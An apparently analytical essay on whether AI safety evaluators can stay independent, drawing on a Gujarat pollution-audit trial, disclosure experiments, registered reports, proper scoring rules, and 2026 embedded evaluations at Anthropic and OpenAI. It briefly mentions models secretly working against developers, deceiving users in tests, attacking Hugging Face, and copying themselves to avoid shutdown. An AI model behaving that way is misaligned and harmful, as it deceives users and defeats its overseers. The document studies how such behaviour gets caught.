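The engineers also re-checked some of the factories that had hired their own auditors. The auditors had reported that 7% of these factories exceeded the legal limit for particulates (soot and dust from boiler chimneys), but the engineers found that 59% did. The auditors had reported 73% of the factories in a narrow range just below the limit, where the engineers found only 19%. Some factories were much cleaner than their audits showed, which suggests that auditors were writing down a passing number without measuring anything.

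Across all pollutants, 29% of the readings under the old system falsely showed a factory within the limit. The new system reduced this share by about four-fifths, to between 5% and 6%. Auditors under the new system still misreported some readings, placing 39% of factories just below the particulate limit when only 14% belonged there.

In the second year, 15 audit firms worked under both systems at the same time. They reported more pollution at factories assigned to them than at factories that had hired them, so the improvement came from changed incentives rather than from the new system attracting more honest auditors. Random assignment could likewise stop an AI company from choosing a lenient evaluator, but it would not add sceptics to a field that donors had filled with worried people.

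Factories under the new system also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. A few extremely dirty factories in the comparison group account for part of that difference, which shrank to 0.11 when Duflo and colleagues capped the highest 1% of readings. Nearly all the reduction came from the worst polluters, and the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. The regulator's penalties probably explain this. The regulator threatened to close the factory or cut off its utilities in under 10% of cases when pollution was less than 1.5 times the limit, but in over 70% when it was more than ten times the limit.

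### What the auditor trial can't separate

Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so we can't tell how much each contributed. They had too few factories to test the parts separately, and they doubt that some parts would work alone. Paying auditors from a central fund helps little if the factory still chooses the auditor, and an auditor whose work nobody re-checks can take a higher fee and still guess.

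The accuracy bonus is the only change with some evidence of its separate effect, because it started a year later than the others. The pollution that auditors reported under the new system fell during the first year, then jumped by about a quarter of a standard deviation when the bonuses began. But the researchers didn't randomize the timing, so something else that changed that winter could have contributed.

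Inspecting factories more often achieved much less. *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms*, a report from October 2013, describes a second experiment that the same team ran alongside the first. Recently retired officials raised the number of inspections at randomly chosen factories from about two a year to four. Inspectors cited these factories for more violations, but a preliminary analysis found no significant fall in pollution. Duflo and colleagues think too many steps still separated an inspection from a penalty. If so, the number of tests an AI company allows is a poor measure of how much outside scrutiny restrains it.

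Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the new audits cost $1,300 per factory and produced benefits of $7,300. According to 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India*, the regulator later acted on the advice to assign auditors at random and pay them a set fee. But the trial lasted only two years, and the engineers might have begun colluding with the auditors they were checking if it had run longer.

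### Could AI evaluation work the same way?

The trial corrected understatement by auditors who depended on the companies they audited, so it is more relevant to third-party evaluators than to nonprofits funded by grants. A similar system for AI would have companies pay into a common fund. An outside body would then draw an evaluator from a list of qualified ones, and a second team would repeat a fifth of the tests. Some evaluators have adopted their own conflict-of-interest rules, but these can't have the same effect because they don't change who chooses the evaluator.

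The Gujarat trial had several advantages that AI evaluation mostly lacks. The law set a limit for each pollutant, and auditors and engineers measured pollution with the same equipment. More auditors volunteered than the trial needed. With AI, two competent teams can reach different conclusions about the same model because one wrote better prompts. Few organizations have the skills to test the newest models. A second team checking the first team's results would also need access to the same version of the model, which the company may have replaced by then.

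AI researchers seldom re-check one another's safety claims. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) examined ten papers on making AI systems safe and found none that cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external test of its main claim. Navaie classified the papers alone, and with a sample of ten, the true share of papers citing such a check could be as high as 28%. Even 28% would be low for a field whose claims may decide whether a company releases a model.

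### When disclosure makes advice worse

A much easier remedy is to keep the same funding and disclose it. Loewenstein, Cain and Sah point out in *The Limits of Transparency* that nearly every policy on conflicts of interest includes disclosure. The hope is that readers will adjust for possible bias if they know that a donor worried about AI paid for a report.

Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, used jars of coins to test the effect of disclosing conflicts of interest. The 147 students who took part were either advisers or guessers. Advisers examined each jar closely and knew it held between $10 and $30. Guessers saw it for about ten seconds from about three feet away, received a written suggestion from an adviser, and earned more for accurate guesses. Some advisers also earned more when the guess was accurate, but others earned more when it was too high. In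 half of the groups with this conflict of interest, guessers read about it in large bold type.

The jars contained $18.16 on average. Cain's dissertation, also called *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, gives the results in full.

| Average | Adviser paid for accuracy | Adviser paid for high guesses, not disclosed | Adviser paid for high guesses, disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's private estimate | $15.62 | $16.79 | $16.95 |
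| Adviser's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Size of guesser's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |

Disclosure made the advisers exaggerate more. Their suggestions were about $3 above what they privately believed without disclosure and about $7 above with it. Cain and colleagues suggest that advisers may have raised their suggestions because they expected guessers to discount them, and may also have felt less guilty about misleading someone who had been warned. Guessers did discount the advice by about $2.50 more after a disclosure, but the advice had risen by about $4.

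A weakness of these results is that people in this experiment tended to underestimate the jars' value, so biased advice sometimes corrected a mistake. After disclosure, the average guess was within two cents of the true value, and guessers did worse only because their guesses varied more.

Cain and colleagues avoided this problem in a second experiment, in which 261 people estimated the prices of four houses near their university. The guessers had detailed information about each house and kept the same adviser throughout. The houses had sold for about $190,000 on average. Advisers with an undisclosed reason to push the estimate up suggested about $236,000, and those who disclosed the reason suggested about $255,000. Disclosure affected people's earnings in much the same way as in the coin experiment.

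Warnings help so little partly because people find it hard to ignore a number once they have seen it. Cain and Moore asked 112 students questions such as how many people live in the United States, after showing them an answer that was 50% too high or too low. Some students also read that the number came from someone trying to make them answer too high or too low. The number strongly influenced their answers, and the warning had no significant effect. A reader who knows that a worried group estimated a 30% chance of an AI catastrophe may still give a higher estimate than if they had never seen that number.

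Other researchers have found that disclosure reduced bias in experiments where advisers could gain or lose a reputation, where listeners could punish bad advice, or where advisers followed a professional norm of putting clients first. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, reply that these experiments made lying unrealistically easy to spot. For example, some advisers gave a number outside the narrow range in which they knew the true value lay. In one experiment, if the listener asked for punishment, the system automatically fined every adviser who had done this.

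Cain is defending his own earlier finding, but his objection is especially strong for AI. Nobody knows the true range for the chance of an AI catastrophe, so nobody can prove that an adviser went outside it. Cain and Banker also argue that most biased advisers sincerely believe what they say. Doctors, for example, rate the influence of drug company gifts lower than their patients do, according to *Keeping a Clean Reputation*.

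Disclosing funders is still worthwhile, because without it researchers could not have compared tobacco reviews by who paid for them. Disclosure probably helps these researchers, who can check a hundred reports at once, more than it helps someone reading a single report. But even they will miss a lot if authors don't declare their financial ties. *Moving towards less biased research* concludes that medicine relies too heavily on disclosure, partly because many ties go undeclared even in journals that require authors to declare them.

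### Deciding to publish before seeing the result

Researchers normally submit a paper to a journal after they know the results, so dull results can easily go unpublished. With a registered report, the journal's reviewers judge the question and methods before anyone collects the data. If they approve, the journal promises to publish the paper whatever the result, as long as the researchers follow the plan.

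*An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) compared 71 registered reports in psychology with a random sample of 152 ordinary papers. Of the ordinary papers, 96% supported the first hypothesis they tested, compared with 44% of the registered reports. A 96% success rate is hard to explain without biased reporting, because psychologists would have to be right about almost everything they tested and their studies would have to be large enough to detect nearly every effect.

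The comparison was not randomized, however. Researchers may choose registered reports for ideas they doubt, and 41 of the 71 reports were replications of earlier studies. But only half of the 30 that tested something new supported their hypothesis, so replications explain little of the gap.

Suppose 100 teams test AI models for a dangerous ability that none of the models has, and five teams wrongly find it by chance. If all five publish, but only one in ten of the other 95 does, readers will see about 15 studies, a third of which report danger. If all 100 had been registered reports, the share would be 5%. Registered reports would also correct understatement if the missing studies were the ones that found danger, as they might be at an AI company.

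The trial of beginners in a biology laboratory had a weaker version of this safeguard. The researchers had registered their main measure, but no journal had promised to publish the result, so they could have withheld it.

The main difficulty for AI is that reviewing a plan can take months, and by then the company may have replaced the model. Journals could speed this up by approving a test once and letting researchers repeat it on each new model. But they still couldn't stop a company from running its tests privately and submitting only the plans whose results it can already guess.

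### Making opponents work together

In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree design a test together and agree beforehand what each result would mean. The Forecasting Research Institute tried something similar with 22 people in 2023 and published the results in 2024 in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. Half the participants were experts worried about AI and half were sceptics, mostly superforecasters, whereas the organizers of Team B had filled it with people from one side.

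At the start, the median worried participant put the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 25%, and the median sceptic put it at 0.1%. After weeks of reading and discussion, the medians were 20% and 0.12%. We would expect a larger change if the two sides had disagreed only because they didn't know each other's best arguments.

The participants also looked for questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would change their minds. One of the best was whether METR or a similar evaluator would find that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Yet the institute expected the answer to narrow the 20-point gap by only about one percentage point. The participants disagreed mostly about what would happen much later and how readily people and institutions adapt to new dangers.

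Agreeing on who will judge the result may be as important as agreeing on that question, because the two sides may not trust the evaluator equally. A sceptic could dismiss a frightening finding because worried people ran the test, and a worried participant could dismiss a reassuring one because the company had limited the testers' access.

The experiment had no comparison group and was too small to show whether such projects reduce bias. It did produce a written record of what each side expects, which will make it harder for either side to claim later that events have proved it right. The two sides also agreed more than their headline figures suggest. The sceptics gave a median probability of 30%, and the worried participants 40%, for a wider range of severe harms from AI over the next thousand years.

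### Paying people for accurate probabilities

Another approach is to pay forecasters according to how accurate they turn out to be. The most common formula is the Brier score, a penalty equal to

(*p* − outcome)²,

where *p* is the probability the forecaster gave, and the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't.

Suppose an analyst believes that some AI accident has a 10% chance of happening this year. If she reports 10%, her penalty will be 0.81 if it happens and 0.01 if it doesn't. She expects a penalty of

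0.1 × 0.81 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.09.

If she exaggerates and reports 40%, the possible penalties are 0.36 and 0.16, and she expects

0.1 × 0.36 + 0.9 × 0.16 = 0.18.

Exaggerating doubles her expected penalty. In general, someone who believes *q* and reports *p* expects a penalty of

*q*(1 − *q*) + (*p* − *q*)².

The first part depends only on what she believes, so her report can't change it. The second is smallest when she reports what she believes, which is why statisticians call this a "proper" scoring rule. The rule discourages overstatement and understatement equally, since an analyst who believes 40% and reports 10% also adds 0.09 to her expected penalty.

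If the penalty were the unsquared distance between *p* and the outcome, the analyst would expect a penalty of 0.18 for reporting 10% but only 0.10 for reporting zero, so the rule would reward her for denying the danger.

Even under a proper scoring rule, other rewards can lead an analyst to exaggerate. Suppose an analyst believes a risk is 10%. Her research group fines her $1,000 times her Brier score, while a donor's approval is worth $20 to her for every ten points she adds to her estimate. She does best by reporting 20%, because beyond that her expected fine rises faster than the reward. If the fine were $10,000 times the score, she would report 11%. Scoring reduces exaggeration without eliminating it, and works best when accuracy is worth much more to the analyst than approval.

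For rare events, the penalty for exaggerating becomes too small to matter. If the analyst believes a disaster has a 0.1% chance and reports 1%, she has exaggerated tenfold, but she expects to lose only an extra 0.000081 points, or about eight cents at $1,000 per point.

It is also hard to tell from experience who exaggerated. Suppose an organization warns of 100 unrelated disasters, giving each a 1% chance, and none happens. If the true chance of each was 1%, there was a 37% chance that none would happen. If the true chance was 0.1%, there was a 90% chance that none would. This outcome is therefore some evidence that the organization exaggerated, but not enough to conclude that it did.

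Accurate forecasts of distant disasters are even harder to reward. An analyst who makes a forecast for 2100 will probably die before it can be scored, and if humans went extinct, nobody would be left to pay or be paid. The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament partly avoided the wait by rewarding people for predicting other forecasters' answers. Those predictions can be scored right away, but this method also rewards people for guessing the popular view, even when they think it is wrong.

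Scoring forecasts is more useful for questions that will be resolved soon, such as whether a model will pass a given test next year or how many beginners will complete a laboratory task. A funder could ask all applicants for such forecasts, whichever side of the debate they are on, and publish their scores. Bad scores would give the funder a reason to doubt an applicant's other estimates, though good scores would not prove that the applicant was right about extinction.

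### Comparing the designs

The designs correct different errors, so a funder worried about exaggeration and a regulator worried about company influence might choose different ones.

| Design | Error it could correct | Strength of evidence | Main obstacle to using it for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random assignment, central payment, re-checks and accuracy bonuses | Understatement by evaluators that depend on a company | Strong for pollution audits: a randomized trial, but of the whole package | There is no agreed measure of danger, and few evaluators are qualified. |
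| More frequent inspections alone | Understatement | A randomized trial found no significant fall in pollution, in a preliminary analysis | Companies may face no penalty for a bad result. |
| Disclosure of conflicts | Both, if readers adjust correctly | Mixed: laboratory experiments found both benefit and harm | Nobody knows how much to discount an estimate, or can prove that it is biased. |
| Registered reports | Both, when they result from unpublished studies | Moderate: a large difference, but no randomization | Models change during the review, and companies can keep tests private. |
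| Adversarial collaboration | Both, when they result from hearing one side | Weak: 22 people, no comparison group and little change in their views | Events before 2030 would settle little of the disagreement. |
| Proper scoring rules | Both, when forecasters misreport what they believe | Mathematically proven for forecasters who care only about their expected score | Disasters are too rare or too distant to score. |

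## Rules now governing AI evaluators and their funders

Pollution auditors in Gujarat became more honest after factories stopped choosing and paying them. Several leading AI evaluators now refuse fees from the companies they examine, but the companies still choose them, decide what they can see and can end the arrangement. The rules evaluators have written for themselves mostly cover ties to AI companies and do much less about donors who might welcome a frightening result.

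### METR at Anthropic

In September 2026 Dario Amodei promised outside evaluators "employee-like access" to Anthropic and compared them to the government examiners who work inside banks. By 15 October METR had started work there, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). EconoTimes reports in *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) that six METR employees now have company equipment and desks and can use internal tools. Boero (2026) adds in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic cannot veto what they publish. Anthropic's other evaluators, including SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, have less access and narrower rights to publish.

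Anthropic can, however, remove information from METR's reports. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI is speeding up the company's research. Anthropic had the right to redact anything non-public from it, and removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still publish its main conclusions and say which of them depended on the missing evidence.

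METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Critics can't show whether METR chose ones that were too alarming or too mild, so readers have to trust its judgment. The assessment has already led some people to call for new regulation, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

METR was at least willing to contradict Anthropic. The company's public risk report in August said that AI had sped up its research a lot, though by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was more hesitant in a private version, which METR read. Anthropic's central estimate there was just below two, and it thought a higher figure was plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been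 more informative. Anthropic's public statement was true, but a reader could easily have taken it to mean a factor of 1.3.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that its July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but METR thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. In May, METR (2026) had also said that an earlier Anthropic report did not adequately support its conclusion on the same subject.

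So evaluators that depend on a company for access can still criticize it. We can't tell from these criticisms whether METR would have been harsher if Anthropic couldn't replace it.

### OpenAI's four pilots

Sam Altman matched Amodei's promise on 12 September. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four outside groups that would work with the company. Their terms are narrower than those METR has at Anthropic.

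| Evaluator at OpenAI | What it examines | An important limit |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | It cannot publish what employees say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards | The first phase covers only that run. |
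| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | It cannot publish results about models that only OpenAI uses. |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | It reports mainly to OpenAI's researchers, though it will publish some findings. |

Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal messages. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved contacts Apollo, Apollo must tell OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, which could deter employees who have something awkward to say. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluation, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen these relationships.

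*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that Transluce's access is not comparable to an OpenAI employee's. The pilot lasts six weeks from early December. OpenAI approves the people Transluce sends and decides whether to grant requests for more access. Transluce will report which requests OpenAI refused. It accepts no payment, though OpenAI covers the computing costs.

The ban on discussing unreleased models could hide a great deal. If Transluce found that a released model deceived users in 1% of tests and an unreleased one did so in 12%, it could publish only the 1% figure, and readers would underestimate the risk from the unreleased model. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board would see the full findings, and Transluce can take complaints to the committee but cannot make it act.

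Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to explain its limits in public an essential part of the agreement. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) says OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential evidence, but can't ask for redactions simply because a finding is unfavourable. This protects Apollo's conclusions better than its evidence, since almost anything inside an AI company is confidential.

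### Who may give METR money

METR is funded by donations. It takes no money from AI companies but acknowledges using a significant quantity of free "tokens", the units in which companies sell access to their models. It previously accepted donations from AI company employees as long as they were not senior decision-makers and supplied less than half of its funding. It now refuses all donations made or directed by employees of frontier AI companies. It also promises to reduce conflicts of interest where it can and to disclose the rest in its reports.

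The new rule covers employees but not investors, so a junior Anthropic employee cannot give METR $100, while a major early investor can support it with much more. METR thanks the Survival and Flourishing Fund for recommending grants, and most of the money behind that fund's recommendations has come from Jaan Tallinn, who led Anthropic's 2021 funding round. METR also lists its donors without saying how much each gave, so readers can't tell how much it depends on any one of them.

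By contrast, Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy* allows donations from AI company employees but requires Transluce to publish their share of its revenue. In 2025, Anthropic employees supplied 32% and OpenAI employees 6%. Anthropic's stock market listing could quickly increase its employees' share. If their donations tripled while Transluce's other revenue stayed the same, their share would rise to 59%, which METR's old limit would not have allowed.

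Refusing employees' money makes METR less dependent on people who profit from AI, but more dependent on foundations, some of which are worried about AI. A rule meant to prevent understating AI's dangers can therefore add to the pressure to exaggerate them. The effect may be small, because employees who donate to safety groups are probably worried too. METR's donors also include the Pew Charitable Trusts, the Packard Foundation and Britain's AI Security Institute, which have many interests besides AI catastrophe.

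### What AEF-1 requires

The AI Evaluator Forum published a standard called AEF-1 in December 2025. Transluce's *Governance* says Transluce founded and chairs the forum, so evaluators wrote the rules they would follow. The table gives the clauses most relevant to independence, mainly as quoted in Bak-Coleman's *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026).

| Clause | Requirement | What it leaves open |
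|---|---|---|
| 2.2 | The company under evaluation must not control the evaluator's organization or finances. | A rival of that company could control them. |
| 2.3 | The evaluator must publish and follow a conflict-of-interest policy. | Policies can differ as much as METR's and Transluce's do on employees' donations. |
| 2.4 | The evaluator must clearly disclose potential conflicts relevant to the evaluation. | People can disagree about what is relevant. |
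| 2.4(3) | The evaluator must disclose any stake that a competitor of the company holds in it. | Disclosure doesn't remove the competitor's influence. |
| 2.4(5) | The evaluator must say whether its staff also work for the company or a direct competitor. | Former jobs, past consulting and job offers don't count. |

The standard also covers shares held by an evaluator's spouse, partner or dependants. Bak-Coleman says it is too lenient about other family members, friends and colleagues.

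The AI Evaluator Forum later set stricter conditions for evaluators who work inside AI companies. Its *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) says that the companies should not own or govern these evaluators, do other significant business with them, or reward them for particular findings. Accenture appears to fail the condition on other business. In December 2025 it agreed to train about 30,000 of its staff to use Anthropic's Claude and to sell services based on it, so a harsh report on Anthropic could hurt Accenture's own sales.

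### Bak-Coleman's loopholes

Bak-Coleman's most striking example is a METR evaluator who was discussing a job with Anthropic while working on the October assessment. METR correctly answered "No" to the checklist question about whether any evaluator also worked for the company. But METR did disclose the talks in the disclosure section of its own report, which is Bak-Coleman's source. The general duty in clause 2.4 seems to cover them too. His underlying objection is that disclosure depended on METR's conscientiousness, and that a less careful organization could have completed the same checklist without mentioning the talks.

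Disclosure also seems too weak for this conflict. Someone who hopes Anthropic will soon hire them shouldn't be judging Anthropic, even if they disclose that hope. Under US law, senior bank examiners must wait a year after leaving their agency before they can join a bank they had just supervised. OpenAI lists "cool off periods" among its rules for assessors.

Bak-Coleman also names Tom Cunningham, who left OpenAI for METR in 2025 and is still on METR's staff list. Cunningham is credited in METR's May 2026 *Frontier Risk Report*, which evaluated OpenAI among others. Bak-Coleman says the report's checklist did not mention Cunningham's old job. The journal *PNAS* asks authors to declare competing interests from the previous 48 months, which would have covered that job. Such a rule would be easy to adopt, though in a field this small many evaluators would have something to declare.

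Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025, and Goodfire now assesses OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival. If Anthropic still owns those shares, clause 2.4(3) would require Goodfire to disclose them, but clause 2.2 would not stop it from evaluating OpenAI. Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. Anthropic's investment could encourage Goodfire to exaggerate OpenAI's problems, while the prospect of a later sale to OpenAI could encourage it to play them down.

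Bak-Coleman's two other main objections concern evaluators' future access and donors' shareholdings. AEF-1 can do little about access. An evaluator who wants to return next year has a reason not to offend the company, and disclosing that reason doesn't remove it. It would go away only if someone other than the company chose the next evaluator. The shareholdings problem would be easier to fix, since evaluators could ask every large donor to declare its stakes in AI companies. Some donors would refuse, but evaluators could publish the refusals.

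### Is METR a check on Anthropic?

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) answers "No" and makes a broader case than Bak-Coleman does. Gyges wrote in mid-September, before METR's embedded work began, and mainly attacked Amodei's comparison with bank examiners. Bank examiners work for the government and have legal powers, whereas METR works for itself and Anthropic can ask it to leave.

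METR's disclosures support much of what Gyges says about personal ties. METR has said that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reports a closer connection at OpenAI. METR investigated how OpenAI's models had attacked the AI company Hugging Face, and one of the lead investigators is married to Paul Christiano, who recently joined the board of OpenAI's foundation. METR's spokesperson replied that Christiano joined after the investigation ended. That answers the charge that an investigator was married to a sitting board member, but not whether his appointment was already being discussed during the investigation.

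Gyges also argues that free tokens are payment, because AI companies sell tokens and METR's could be worth millions of dollars. METR confirms that it receives free tokens. An evaluator can't test a model without using it, so tokens for a particular evaluation are more like access than payment. Free tokens for METR's other research are harder to defend, because a company could withdraw them without obstructing any evaluation.

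The argument about donors is weaker. Gyges traces $10 million of METR's funding to a RAND programme that Coefficient Giving had funded. He suspects that both sides understood where the money would go, but concedes that this is unproven. METR names neither organization on its funding page, although it mentions "many others". It lists Ajeya Cotra, who used to direct AI safety grants at Coefficient Giving, among its staff, which fits Gyges's point that people move between the two. Even if the money came from Coefficient Giving, its effect is unclear, because Coefficient Giving's main donors had a stake in Anthropic and also fear AI.

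Gyges is right that METR is tiny compared with Anthropic. METR lists 25 technical staff, while Anthropic has thousands of employees. METR's later reports show that a small team can catch a misleading statement if it knows where to look, but it couldn't monitor everything the company does. *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, an older post, says METR had not intended to claim that it was auditing anyone or providing "meaningful oversight". Gyges accuses METR of failing to correct Amodei's comparison, and that post would have been a good starting point for a correction.

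### How other fields do it

Since 1980 the US government and vehicle makers have jointly paid for the Health Effects Institute in Boston, which studies air pollution. An independent board oversees it. One committee of scientists chooses and supervises the research, and a separate committee reviews the results, which the institute publishes whatever they show.

The institute has published revisions in both directions. In the 1990s industry groups disputed a Harvard study that found death rates 26% higher in the most polluted of six American cities than in the cleanest. The institute had other scientists reanalyse the data, and in 2000 they reported 28%. Two years later, researchers discovered that a software setting had inflated the results of a large study the institute had funded. The institute published the correction, which lowered the estimated rise in daily deaths for each extra ten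 micrograms of particles per cubic metre of air from 0.4% to between 0.2% and 0.3%.

German carmakers, by contrast, ran a research group without the government. In 2014 the group paid for an experiment in which monkeys breathed exhaust from a Volkswagen whose software was designed to cheat emissions tests. The comparison suggests that sharing costs is not enough unless someone besides the industry helps decide how to spend the money.

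| Arrangement | Who pays | Who appoints | Can a company end it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health Effects Institute | Government and vehicle makers, about half each | An independent board | It can stop paying, but it doesn't control the studies. |
| Resident examiners at large national banks | Banks, through compulsory fees | The government | No |
| Nuclear resident inspectors | Mostly plant owners, through compulsory fees | The government | No |
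| Britain's AI Security Institute | Taxpayers | The government | It can refuse access that it gives voluntarily. |
| METR at Anthropic | Donors | METR, after Anthropic chooses METR | Yes |

Government inspectors have also missed serious problems. In 2012 JPMorgan lost more than $6 billion on bad trades, even though about 65 government examiners worked there. A Senate investigation found that the bank had withheld information and that its regulator had failed to follow up on warning signs. A 2009 review for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York found that its supervisors had become too deferential to banks. Six METR employees, who have no legal powers, can fail in the same ways.

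American nuclear plants must give resident inspectors the same immediate access as regular employees, so the phrase Amodei used describes existing law in another industry. Inspectors usually leave a site after seven years at most so that they don't grow too close to its staff. Even so, in 2001 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission let the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio postpone a safety inspection. A few months later, workers found that acid had eaten through about six inches of steel on top of the reactor, leaving only a thin lining. The commission's inspector general concluded that the commission's wish to spare the owner financial harm had strongly influenced its decision to allow the delay.

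A company can't expel a regulator that has a legal right of access, but the regulator can still sympathize with the company or exaggerate the dangers. Critics have long accused the Nuclear Regulatory Commission of excessive caution. Regulators have a reason to be too cautious, because they are blamed for accidents but seldom for safe nuclear plants that never get built. In 2024 Congress told the commission to revise its mission so that it would not unnecessarily limit nuclear power.

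Government AI institutes depend on ministers rather than donors or customers. In 2025 Britain replaced "Safety" with "Security" in its institute's name, and the United States dropped "Safety" from the name of its own. An American institute would find it awkward to warn that AI could destroy humanity while the president calls the idea a hoax. But researchers at the British institute wrote one of the best critiques of exaggerated claims about AI scheming, which suggests that public money can support scepticism about a danger as well as warnings of it.

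Two recent proposals would bring AI evaluation closer to these models. Tech Policy Press' *A plan to fund independent assessments of general purpose AI* suggests that frontier AI companies pay into a common fund, which the Frontier Model Forum would help start. That would stop any one company from cutting off an evaluator's income, but the forum represents the companies, so it shouldn't also choose the evaluators. Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a separate body to accredit and fund evaluators. This body would be closer to the Health Effects Institute and would do more to correct understatement of AI's dangers. Whether it also corrected exaggeration would depend on whether it accredited sceptics.

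### What would catch an exaggeration

The clauses of AEF-1 that Bak-Coleman discusses, like METR's ban on employees' donations, are about AI companies, their competitors and people with a financial stake in them. An evaluator could satisfy all of these rules while relying entirely on grants from one donor who is convinced that AI will kill everyone. Transluce goes a little further by refusing money from any funder who wants editorial control or tries to forbid a line of research. But a donor can favor alarming research without editorial control, by renewing grants to the researchers who produce it.

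The company under evaluation can be a check on exaggeration, because it has its own data and usually has a reason to object if an evaluator makes it look more dangerous than it is. This check is less reliable when the finding is also flattering. METR published its assessment of Anthropic's research two weeks before the company sold shares to the public, and investors might have been pleased to hear that AI had doubled the speed of its research. Anthropic had leaned toward the lower figure in its August statement, so there is no sign that it wanted METR to exaggerate, but it had less reason than usual to complain if METR did. No single company has the data or the motive to challenge every claim about AI in general.

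Scored forecasts would help because they work even when the evidence is secret. Suppose METR's team privately sees Anthropic's data and estimates a 60% chance that AI will be making research there three times as fast by the end of 2027, while a sceptical team with the same access estimates 20%. Both could publish their numbers without revealing anything confidential. If research didn't speed up that much, METR's penalty under the Brier score would be 0.36 and the sceptics' would be 0.04. One question would prove little, but a few dozen would begin to show whether either team's forecasts were regularly too high or too low. A third group would have to measure the outcome, since both Anthropic and the forecasters would have a stake in the result. No current rule seems to require anything like this.

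The rules don't guarantee sceptics a place either. The forum comes closest in its letter, where it asks companies to embed several evaluators with "differing viewpoints" and let them explain where they disagree. That could expose both errors, though a company could comply by choosing evaluators who disagree about methods but share the same fears. Coefficient Giving chose to fund sceptical researchers and could stop. Among the organizations Anthropic has named, Hugging Face might add the most variety. One of its researchers criticized the AI Impacts survey for leaving out AI ethics experts, and its policy chief, Irene Solaiman, said in October that evaluators need expertise and repeatable tests as well as access. Anthropic was then only in early discussions with Hugging Face.
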